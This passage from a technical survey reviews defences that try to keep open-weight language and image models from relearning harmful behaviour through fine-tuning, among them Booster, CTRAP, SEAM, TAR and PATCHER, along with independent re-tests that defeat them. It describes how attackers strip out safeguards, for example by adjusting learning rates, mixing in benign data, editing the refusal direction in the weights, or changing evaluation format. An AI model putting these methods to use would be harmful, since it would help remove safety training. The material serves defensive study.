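together with an ordinary unlearning loss. $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the loss on the removed concept, $\mathcal{L}_r$ the loss on the retain set, and $\zeta$ sets how much the damage counts. The bracket measures how much harm the simulated attack does to retained abilities, so the outer loop tries to increase it. For one small step, this means shortening the harmful gradient and turning it against the retain gradient.

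This method differentiates through the simulated fine-tuning steps and so uses second derivatives, unlike SOPHON and MUDMAN. The term for retained abilities depends on these derivatives, as in other self-destruction defences.

Gao and colleagues added the method to six existing ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the models on either explicit images or harmless images of animals, furniture, houses and trees. The table shows the percentage of generated images that a detector classed as nude, averaged over the six removal methods. For the original model, the figure was 97.2%.

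| | Before fine-tuning | 50 steps on explicit images | 300 steps on explicit images | 300 steps on harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 6.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
| With meta-unlearning | 0.9 | 11.0 | 28.9 | 5.0 |

Meta-unlearning clearly slows relearning during the first 50 steps, when the score rises by 10 points instead of 21, but it does not prevent relearning. Over 300 steps the score rises by 28 points instead of 33, so half of the remaining gap in scores comes from the lower starting point.

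The damage to related concepts was also short-lived. Gao and colleagues asked one protected model for pictures of a woman while fine-tuning it on explicit images. After one step the picture had no human features, but recognisable women returned over the next eleven steps, though the quality stayed low. The harmless fine-tuning did not cause such damage, but none of it involved pictures of people. Fine-tuning on ordinary portraits is more likely to trigger the defence by accident.

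Longer simulations did not help here, although they helped with MLAC and TAR. For one of the six methods, the score after explicit fine-tuning rose from 26.8% with one simulated step to 28.2% with three and 32.4% with five.

### Projection instead of simulation

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to get similar protection without simulating an attack. They start with a model from which another method has already erased a concept, and choose harmless concepts that look similar. For a golf ball, these include a pearl and an egg. They run the model on prompts for these concepts, record the inputs to each layer, and find the main directions $M$ in which the inputs vary. A setting $\gamma$ determines how much of the variation these directions must cover. The model then gets 100 more training steps, usually on the erasure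 loss, with each layer's gradient $G$ replaced by

$$G\leftarrow G-G\,MM^{\top}$$

This removes any change that would affect inputs along those directions, so the layer processes them as before. Aladawi and colleagues claim that it also prevents later fine-tuning from undoing the erasure, but that doesn't follow, because the projection constrains only the defender's 100 steps. An attacker's gradients can point in any direction, so whether the method resists relearning has to be tested experimentally.

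They compared it with meta-unlearning on two concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuning each model in ten stages on images unrelated to the erased concept. A concept counted as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of the generated images and their score for matching the prompt was close to the original model's.

| | Erasure alone | With projection | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
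| Van Gogh's style: stage of revival | 6 | None | 7 |
| Van Gogh's style: highest recognition rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball: stage of revival | 1 | 4 | None |
| Golf ball: highest recognition rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Training time | – | About 6 minutes | About 2 hours |
| GPU memory | – | About 12 GB | Over 40 GB |

Aladawi and colleagues conclude that projection suits styles, which they think are spread across many layers, and that simulation suits objects, which they think are more concentrated. Two concepts are too few to establish this. For Van Gogh, the difference between revival and no revival also depends partly on the threshold, since 28.6% and 35.2% lie just on either side of it. The difference in compute is much clearer. Projection did not help where the original erasure had failed, and no value of $\gamma$ delayed revival for golf balls erased by changing only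 the layers that link text to image.

### What each method asks of a relearned model

The methods also differ in what counts as success after relearning begins. MUDMAN's objective is for the relearning copy to predict the forget text badly or, in the WMDP experiment, with high entropy. It measures retained abilities only on the main model, so it does not distinguish a copy that has failed to relearn biology from one that has stopped working. The MMLU limit in the MUDMAN experiments does not make this distinction either, because it applied during unlearning and not after the attack. SOPHON has the same limitation, since its loss on the original task applies only before the simulated attack.

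Meta-unlearning deliberately trains the model so that relearning the removed concept makes it worse at harmless tasks. This could deter an attacker who wants a generally useful model, but it makes honest fine-tuning riskier if the user's data resembles the removed concept. Projection training never produces a relearned model, so it doesn't optimize how one behaves. It therefore takes little compute, but the developer learns how fast the concept returns only by attacking the finished model.

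## Defences built on a single simulated step

TAR runs 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning for every update to the model it protects. Other defences use less compute by simulating only one step, or by skipping the simulation and constraining the gradients at the starting weights. Their objectives correspond closely to terms in the one-step expansions given earlier. Booster shrinks the harmful gradient, while CTRAP and SEAM try to make harmful fine-tuning damage the rest of the model.

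Booster and CTRAP assume a weaker attacker than TAR does. In their setting, a company fine-tunes its model on data that customers upload, and keeps the weights. A customer can include harmful examples but can't choose the optimiser or the learning rate. SEAM instead assumes an attacker who has the weights.

### Booster: a smaller drop in harmful loss

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to ordinary refusal training. The penalty is the amount by which one harmful step lowers the harmful loss:

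$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests. Dividing the harmful gradient by its length gives every simulated step the same length $\alpha$. To first order, the bracketed term equals $\alpha\lVert g_h\rVert$, so the penalty shrinks the harmful gradient.

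Huang and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which replaces the gradient of the bracket with the difference between the harmful gradients before and after the step. With a step of fixed length, this captures the whole effect on the harmful gradient to leading order, whereas it would capture only half with an ordinary gradient step. This is because changing the weights can change only the direction of a fixed-length step, and turning the step slightly away from the steepest direction hardly affects how far the loss falls. The approximation gets worse as the defence succeeds, because the part it neglects matters more as the harmful gradient shrinks.

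Fixing the step length also helps against the false resistance in the two-parameter model. At $b=5$ an ordinary step overshot, and the defender responded by making $b$ larger. A step of length 0.1 takes the output only to 0.5, so the defender correctly lowers $b$. But with a length of 1 the output jumps to 5, and the problem returns.

Booster has a similar limit in practice. After an attack, 8.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful with a step size of $\alpha=0.1$, compared with 31.8% with $\alpha=0$, which switches the defence off. With $\alpha=0.5$, 72.4% were harmful, much worse than with no defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that large steps make training unstable and no longer resemble a real attack.

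Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss, not its level. In Huang and colleagues' plots, the Booster model's harmful loss is fairly low when the attack begins and then falls slowly. A word that is already probable produces a smaller gradient, so making harmful answers somewhat more probable is one way to reduce the penalty. The refusal loss limits how probable those answers can become. Huang and colleagues had first tried raising the cross-entropy after the simulated step, but the cross-entropy grew so large that the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

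The main tests used 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions and answers. The simulated attacker then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 passes over film-review sentiment data with harmful examples mixed in. A classifier judged the model's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts, and the table shows the percentage it judged harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful examples | Ordinary refusal training | Booster |
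|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 50 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 100 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 200 | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 250 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

Booster helps a great deal against small attacks, but half of the answers were harmful after the largest one. Accuracy on the ordinary task did not suffer, averaging 93.0% or more in both series of tests. With 100 harmful examples, Booster also reduced the harmfulness score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. It helped much less when the customer's data consisted of general instructions and the fine-tuning ran for 100 passes (40.7% without Booster, 36.7% with it).

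The defence needs few harmful examples of its own. Fifty brought the score down to 5.1%, though with 20 it was 54.0%. Each update requires three gradients, and training took a little over three times as long as ordinary refusal training.

### CTRAP: one step towards collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that slowing relearning will not be enough, because a capable model can learn harmful behaviour afresh from the attacker's data. They fine-tuned two unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Both started with a higher harmful loss than the undefended model, but the difference was almost gone after 400 steps. Their own method, the Collapse Trap, is a self-destruction defence:

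$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta-\alpha g_h),\qquad \mathcal{L}_c=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e\mid\text{context})\big]$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ covers refusals and ordinary helpful answers. The collapse loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when the model predicts one fixed token $e$, such as "error", at every position of an ordinary dialogue.

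If $g_c$ is the gradient of the collapse loss and $g_h$ is the gradient of the harmful fine-tuning loss, one small harmful step changes the collapse loss by $-\alpha\,(g_c\cdot g_h)$. Training therefore aligns the two gradients more closely, so that a step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes the output "error" more likely. Yi and colleagues report computing three gradients per update, which suggests that they use the first-order approximation. That approximation suits a self-destruction defence less well than it suits a defence like Booster.

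In the hardest test on Gemma-2-9B, the attacker used 500 harmful examples and nothing else. The harmful score was 65.5% for the undefended model, above 60% with Booster, and 11.3% with CTRAP. Averaged over attacks with 100 to 500 examples, CTRAP reduced the score from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B. Accuracy after harmless fine-tuning stayed within a point of normal on average, although Qwen2-7B lost three points on school mathematics problems. Like Booster, CTRAP is sensitive to the step size. Making the simulated step ten times larger or smaller than the default raised the harmful score from 2.2% to between 10% and 13%.

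A low harmful score does not show that the model has collapsed. Yi and colleagues plot the collapse loss during harmful fine-tuning and interpret its rise as a sign that the trap is working, but by their formula the loss should fall when the model collapses. The clearest evidence of collapse is a sample answer that begins with three normal words and then repeats "error". In their main experiments, they do not measure the attacked model's general ability or try to repair the model.

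An attacker might easily undo the collapse, because the collapse loss requires only that one token be very probable. If training raises that token's score and leaves the rest of the network intact, the attacker can block the token during generation and recover the other predictions. Yi and colleagues expect the network to lose its ability to use context, since predicting a constant doesn't require it, but gradient descent does not necessarily destroy an ability that is no longer needed. Flipped labels in MLAC raise a similar problem, since a model could score very poorly and still have the information.

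### SEAM: opposed gradients

Wang and colleagues leave out the simulated step and train the relation between two gradients directly. Their method, SEAM (short for self-destructive language model), minimises the cosine similarity

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

where $g_b$ is the gradient on ordinary instructions and answers. At the minimum of $-1$ the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and descending the harmful loss ascends the benign one.

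In the one-step expansion, the damage to the benign ability also depends on the gradients' lengths, which the cosine leaves out. In the two-parameter model with the added benign task, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions at $a=0$ for every positive $b$. With $b=2$, the attacker recovers the harmful behaviour in 2 updates, and the benign loss rises from 0.5 to 0.87. With $b=0.1$, recovery takes 31 updates, and the benign loss reaches 1.46. With the smaller $b$, each step does less damage at first, but the attacker has to move the weights further, so the total damage is greater.

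Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify adding an unlearning loss, which makes the attack take longer. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ falls as the harmful loss rises, but a logarithm makes it fall more slowly as that loss grows, which limits damage to other abilities. The refusal term trains the model on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful prompts. No term directly trains the model on benign answers, because Wang and colleagues found that the refusal term preserved general ability better.

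Removing each term in turn gave results that fit these explanations. Without the refusal term, the model scored close to chance on general questions. Attacks did less damage to general ability without the unlearning term, and almost none without the cosine term.

### The gradient of a cosine

Gradient descent on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$ needs second derivatives, since the loss is itself made of gradients. Write $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_b$ for the two gradients scaled to length one, and $c$ for their cosine. Then

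$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}=\frac{H_h\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{H_b\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert},\qquad \delta_h=\hat g_b-c\,\hat g_h,\qquad \delta_b=\hat g_h-c\,\hat g_b$$

The vector $\delta_h$ is the part of the benign direction that is perpendicular to the harmful gradient. Only this part matters, because changing a gradient's length does not change the cosine. SEAM estimates both Hessian products by finite differences, shifting the weights by $\epsilon\,\delta_h$ for the harmful term and by $\epsilon\,\delta_b$ for the benign one. This takes four gradients, two of them at the shifted weights. Training takes about three times as long as without the cosine term.

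Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the whole estimate is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{M_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right)+O(\epsilon^2)$$

where $M_h$ and $M_b$ measure how quickly the two Hessians change near the current weights. The guarantee is weaker where the curvature changes fast or a gradient is short, and it doesn't cover the rounding errors described earlier. In their experiments $\epsilon=10^{-3}$ worked well, while $10^{-6}$ and values of $10^{-2}$ or more either harmed the model before any attack or weakened the self-destruction. The bound also concerns only the accuracy of a training update, and gives no guarantee about what happens once an attacker moves the weights.

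### Harmfulness and remaining ability

The standard attack on SEAM makes 250 updates on 1,000 harmful examples. Wang and colleagues vary its strength by changing the learning rate. They measure harmfulness as the average score a classifier gives the model's answers, and general ability as average accuracy on four benchmarks, where guessing gives roughly 25%.

| Model | Ability before attack, undefended | Ability before attack, SEAM | SEAM at rate $5\times10^{-5}$: harmfulness / ability | SEAM at rate $10^{-4}$: harmfulness / ability |
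|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 50.8 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 52.5 / 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 0.1 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 16.0 / 26.6 |

Under the same attacks, the undefended models reached harmfulness scores between 74% and 80% and lost at most about seven points of ability. SEAM is far more resistant, though it lowers Llama-3.1-8B's ability by six points before any attack.

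Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. By that rule, the attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B at the lower rate and Llama-3.2-3B at the higher one. The attacker also succeeded against Llama-2-7B when SEAM was trained on seven categories of harm and the attack used the other seven at a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability. These successes are marginal, since all three models were still much less harmful than undefended ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.5% on harmfulness at the higher rate, but its ability was close to guessing, so it would be of little use to an attacker.

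SEAM seems to protect the model in two ways. After the attack at the lower rate, Llama-2-7B still wrote fluent refusals, but at the higher rate it produced strings of disconnected common words. Reducing $\beta$, the weight of the cosine term, from 0.01 to 0.0001 left harmfulness little changed at the lower rate, at 3.3%, but raised it to 67.5% at the higher rate, where ability stayed at 47.3%. The refusal and unlearning losses are therefore enough against the weaker attack, while resistance to the stronger one depends on the opposed gradients.

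Harmless fine-tuning did not trigger the collapse. After training on four ordinary tasks, the defended model's accuracy was within two points of the undefended model's, or better. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. Afterwards, its ability score was 52.4%, and it still refused 98% of unsafe requests.

### Away from the starting weights

SEAM trains the harmful and benign gradients to oppose each other at the released weights, but fine-tuning moves the model away from those weights. After a displacement $\Delta$, the harmful gradient is roughly $g_h+H_h\Delta$ and the benign one $g_b+H_b\Delta$, and these may no longer be opposed. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *A Few Steps Further* against both one-step look-ahead and trained opposition, since nothing enforces either after release. When they ran longer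 attacks, harmfulness rose in every defended run, including those with Booster and CTRAP.

The most direct test would track the cosine during an attack. Wang and colleagues do not do this, though they plot the cosine during the defence's own training and gradients for the released model. Some of their adaptive attacks provide indirect evidence. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, ability fell to 45.5% after 2,500 updates, 39.2% after 12,500 and 25.7% after 50,000. Harmfulness never exceeded 9.9% at these points. Low learning rates had defeated TAR's biology model, but here they only delayed the loss of ability, so the harmful and benign objectives probably remain in conflict well beyond the starting point.

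Wang and colleagues also tried to make the attack follow a different path. Adding random noise to the harmful gradients had little effect. Harmfulness stayed at 6.7% or less when the attack trained only the layers outside the middle of the network, or when it attached small LoRA adapters to two of the attention matrices. It stayed below 9% when the attacker tried to realign the two gradients during the attack.

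An attacker can also add benign data to counteract the damage. When 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions, ability stayed at 50.8% and harmfulness reached 9.5%. The model did not self-destruct, so the low harmfulness must come mainly from the refusal and unlearning losses. In another test, the attacker added a penalty for losing benign ability. Raising its weight from 0 to 0.2 increased harmfulness from 3.1% to 9.4% and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Both were highest at the largest weight tried, so the effect of a heavier penalty or longer training is unclear.

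Opposed gradients offer no protection against attacks that don't use gradient descent. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that they can no longer write to that direction. It succeeded at least 98% of the time against both the ordinary model and the SEAM model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. The attack's success also shows that SEAM's unlearning loss had left much of the harmful ability in place.

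### Repairing a ruined model

Self-destruction is a weak deterrent if the attacker can easily restore the model. Wang and colleagues tried to restore a Llama-2-7B model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes after an attack had reduced its ability to 24.5%. Its ability rose only to 25.5% with harmless instructions, 24.9% with harmful examples and 25.8% with an equal mixture, compared with 51.6% for the original model. Each run took about 62,500 updates, while the attack had taken 250.

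The damage was therefore hard to reverse with this procedure, but the experiment used only one learning rate, and 10,000 examples are very few for rebuilding a language model's general knowledge. An attacker with open weights also doesn't need to repair a collapsed model, because they can copy the released one again. After each failed run, they can start over with a different learning rate, more benign data or an attack that doesn't follow the harmful gradient.

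## Whether the resistance survives other attacks

Developers usually test a defence against attacks they chose themselves, so their results may not hold for other attacks. Other researchers have run their own attacks on many of the published defences, and little of the resistance survived. Prompting and direct edits to the weights have also drawn harmful output from defended models without any fine-tuning.

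In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and an older defence called RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that each was claimed to withstand. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had published RepNoise earlier that year in *Representation Noising*. Without simulating an attack, it trains a model until its hidden states on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

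### Repeating the published attacks

The original test code for RepNoise never shuffled the training data and always chose the model's most probable next word, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were reproducible, but they represented only one of many possible outcomes.

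In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs for each of the three attacks exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's 70.5%.

Suppose an attack succeeds one time in five. A single test has an 80% chance of missing it, and three tests have about a 50% chance of all missing it. An attacker who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and averaging results over random seeds hides this risk.

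The training code also mattered. Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face and kept the same model, data and settings. The RepNoise model was then no more resistant than the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model, and attacks on TAR became more reliable and usually more successful. The two trainers differ in small ways, such as which tokens count towards the loss, that designers would not expect a defence to depend on.

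These attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, well within the limit of up to 5,000 that an early version of the TAR paper claimed it could resist. The paper's current version tests attacks of 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues that found a similar gap across the field. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result from outside testers was resistance to several hundred.

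### Resistance from unstable training

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during fine-tuning. In the failed runs, the gradients were enormous for the first few steps and the loss jumped. The researchers suspect the resulting updates were so large that they broke the model. With a gentler learning-rate schedule, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the model consistently recovered most of its biology score.

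The two-parameter model with $b=5$ had the same weakness. TAR's objective does not distinguish a model that is hard to retrain from one whose training diverges at the simulated learning rates. Tamirisa and colleagues could add gentler schedules to their simulated attacks, but the defence would still depend on which attacks they included. The explanation may not hold for chemistry and cybersecurity, which Qi and colleagues did not re-test.

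A second set of experiments changed the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on its own retain set, and it regained most of its biology score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless questions and answers were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. Like the Wikitext tests by McKinney and colleagues, these experiments suggest that the earlier training had not removed the ability. The RepNoise result supports this well, but the TAR result is slightly less clear because the first version of the retain set contained biology text by mistake, and any that remained could have taught the model something new.

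### Two versions of the TAR model

There are two public TAR models for biology because of the mistake in the retain set. Tamirisa and colleagues released the first, then removed the biology text from the retain set and trained a second. The table compares both with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were trained from. All figures are percentages except perplexity and the MT-Bench score, which is out of ten.

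| Test by Qi and colleagues | Original model | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology questions, standard format | About 70 | About 25 | About 25 |
| Hazardous biology questions, chat format | – | Over 45 | No similar rise |
| Best of five runs after fine-tuning, each of three attacks | – | – | Over 60 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
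| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

In the standard WMDP format, the question has no chat formatting, and the tester checks which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. Version 1 scored no better than chance in this format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format, the model wrote full answers, and GPT-4o or a human reader matched each answer to an option. Version 1's accuracy was then above 45% without any fine-tuning. The standard format had made the unlearning look more complete than it was.

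Version 2 does not have this weakness, but it answers harmless biology questions badly. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the model often replied with nonsense. Multiple-choice tests understated the damage. The model's MMLU score fell by only about ten points, probably because it just has to pick a letter, but its accuracy was close to zero on mathematics problems that require a written solution. Both versions also answered harmful requests of other kinds more often than the original model did. Training against biology attacks may have made the model forget some of its general refusal training.

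### Longer attacks

Attackers also decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues (May 2026) examined fifteen defences and found that each protects the model against a limited set of attacks. They sorted the defences into four templates by what the defender's loss covers.

| Template | What training protects | Defences | Tested in longer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Good behaviour under small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
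| Information removal | Activations on harmful text that carry little usable structure | RepNoise, KT-IPA | None |
| Look-ahead | The model as it stands after a short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP, Antibody, KT-IPA | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | A link between harmful progress and damage to other abilities | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss for safe and useful behaviour, the first template minimises its worst value near the released weights, and the look-ahead template adds a penalty $R$ on the attacked copy:

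$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the defender anticipates. An attacker can make changes outside $\Delta$ or train for longer than the simulated run, and neither formula applies beyond those limits. Zloczower and colleagues therefore expect resistance to fade as an attack goes on.

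Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They did not attack MLAC, TAR or SEAM, which are also in the classification. The six were Booster, CTRAP, Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning and SDD. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations. VAA disturbs the weights and concentrates on the refusals that fine-tuning erases most easily. SAM-unlearning trains the model to forget harmful answers even when its weights shift slightly. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that harmful fine-tuning should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

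Every attack made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 updates, at one of three learning rates. The StrongREJECT grader rated how useful the model's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts would be to the person asking, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured the model's accuracy on 600 general questions. They took both measurements at 21 points during each run.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. At the same learning rate, Llama-2-7B defended with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general accuracy rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

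The main exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. That model was already weak at release, with a general accuracy of 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. In other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour but the model lost ability. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, leaving the model of little use. CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse, but it did poorly on Zephyr, where harmfulness reached 0.521 and accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

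The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any rise in harmfulness counted, however slight, and each run used a single random seed. The comparison with undefended models is more informative, and on Llama-3.1-8B it shows almost no remaining effect from the defences.

It is less clear that the length of the attack caused the failures. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, in the same part of training as it did for the undefended model. If the defence had held for a while and then failed, harmfulness would have risen later than in the undefended model. During the first pass, a longer attack also uses more distinct harmful examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of examples. These attacks also used many times more harmful data than the tests in the Booster and CTRAP papers, which assume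 that a company controls the fine-tuning.

Experiments that vary the length of the simulated attack give better evidence that the horizon matters. Henderson et al. and Tamirisa et al. both found that longer simulations produced stronger resistance. SEAM kept harmfulness low in its developers' long attacks, but none of these independent tests included it.

### A common benchmark

The TamperBench framework of Hossain and colleagues addresses both problems by searching for a good attack on each model. It includes two attacks that fine-tune on harmless data, six that fine-tune on harmful data and one that disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs. For every pair of model and attack, the procedure is as follows:

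1. Run 40 trials, using an automated search to choose the attack's settings.
2. After each trial, measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.
3. Discard any trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of its value before the attack.
4. Report the highest harmfulness among the remaining trials.

The limit on lost ability keeps the search from choosing attacks that badly damage the model. Without the limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged could score as harmful but be of little practical use to an attacker.

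Each of the 21 models in the main comparison reached a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights the defences' developers had released. TAR was the most resistant of the five, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT scores are higher for answers with useful detail, so a model this weak may score lower partly because its harmful answers are less useful.

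Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the default settings from the original papers. With Booster, SDD and two other defences, harmfulness averaged over the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two more defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness after the attacks was still 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

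For comparison, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, and neither has any special defence. TAR's improvement is therefore smaller than a difference that ordinary post-training can produce. Larger models don't seem to be more resistant. In preliminary tests with one attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Default settings might put a defence at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR. They chose the settings that best resisted a weak attack, which allowed at most 64 steps on data with 2% harmful examples, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned defences. Tuning helped against the weak attack, but under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every setting.

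TamperBench measures whether models keep refusing, so it does not test TAR's main claim, which is about hazardous knowledge. The re-test by Qi and colleagues is more relevant evidence on that claim.

### Simulating longer attacks

If a defence fails because its simulated attacks are too short, longer ones should help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that makes them affordable by using each simulated attack many times. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the change in the weights, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 updates, the defender trains the original model to refuse harmful requests both with and without this change:

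$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss on refusals and $\alpha$ is one half. The defender then runs a new attack on the updated model and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. This takes 4,500 simulated attack steps for 15,000 defence updates, whereas running a fresh 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, but less time than Booster.

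Because $\delta$ stays fixed while $\theta$ changes, the method uses the first-order approximation. The paper bounds the relative error of the resulting gradient for a real attack of $T$ steps and a simulated one of $S$ steps. For a small step size $\eta$, the error is at most about

$$\eta\,\big[\,C_h\,T+C_r\,G\,(T-S)\,\big]$$

where $C_h$ and $C_r$ limit the curvature of the harmful and refusal losses and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term comes from the missing second derivatives, and it grows with the length of the real attack however long the simulation is. Using the same $\delta$ for $k$ updates adds only a term of order $\eta^2Tk$. The bound assumes plain gradient descent and an attacker with the defender's own data and learning rate, so it doesn't address the criticism that real attacks differ in other ways.

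The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, to which the model gave a fully harmful answer after this fine-tuning.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary refusal training | Booster | PATCHER |
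|---|---|---|---|
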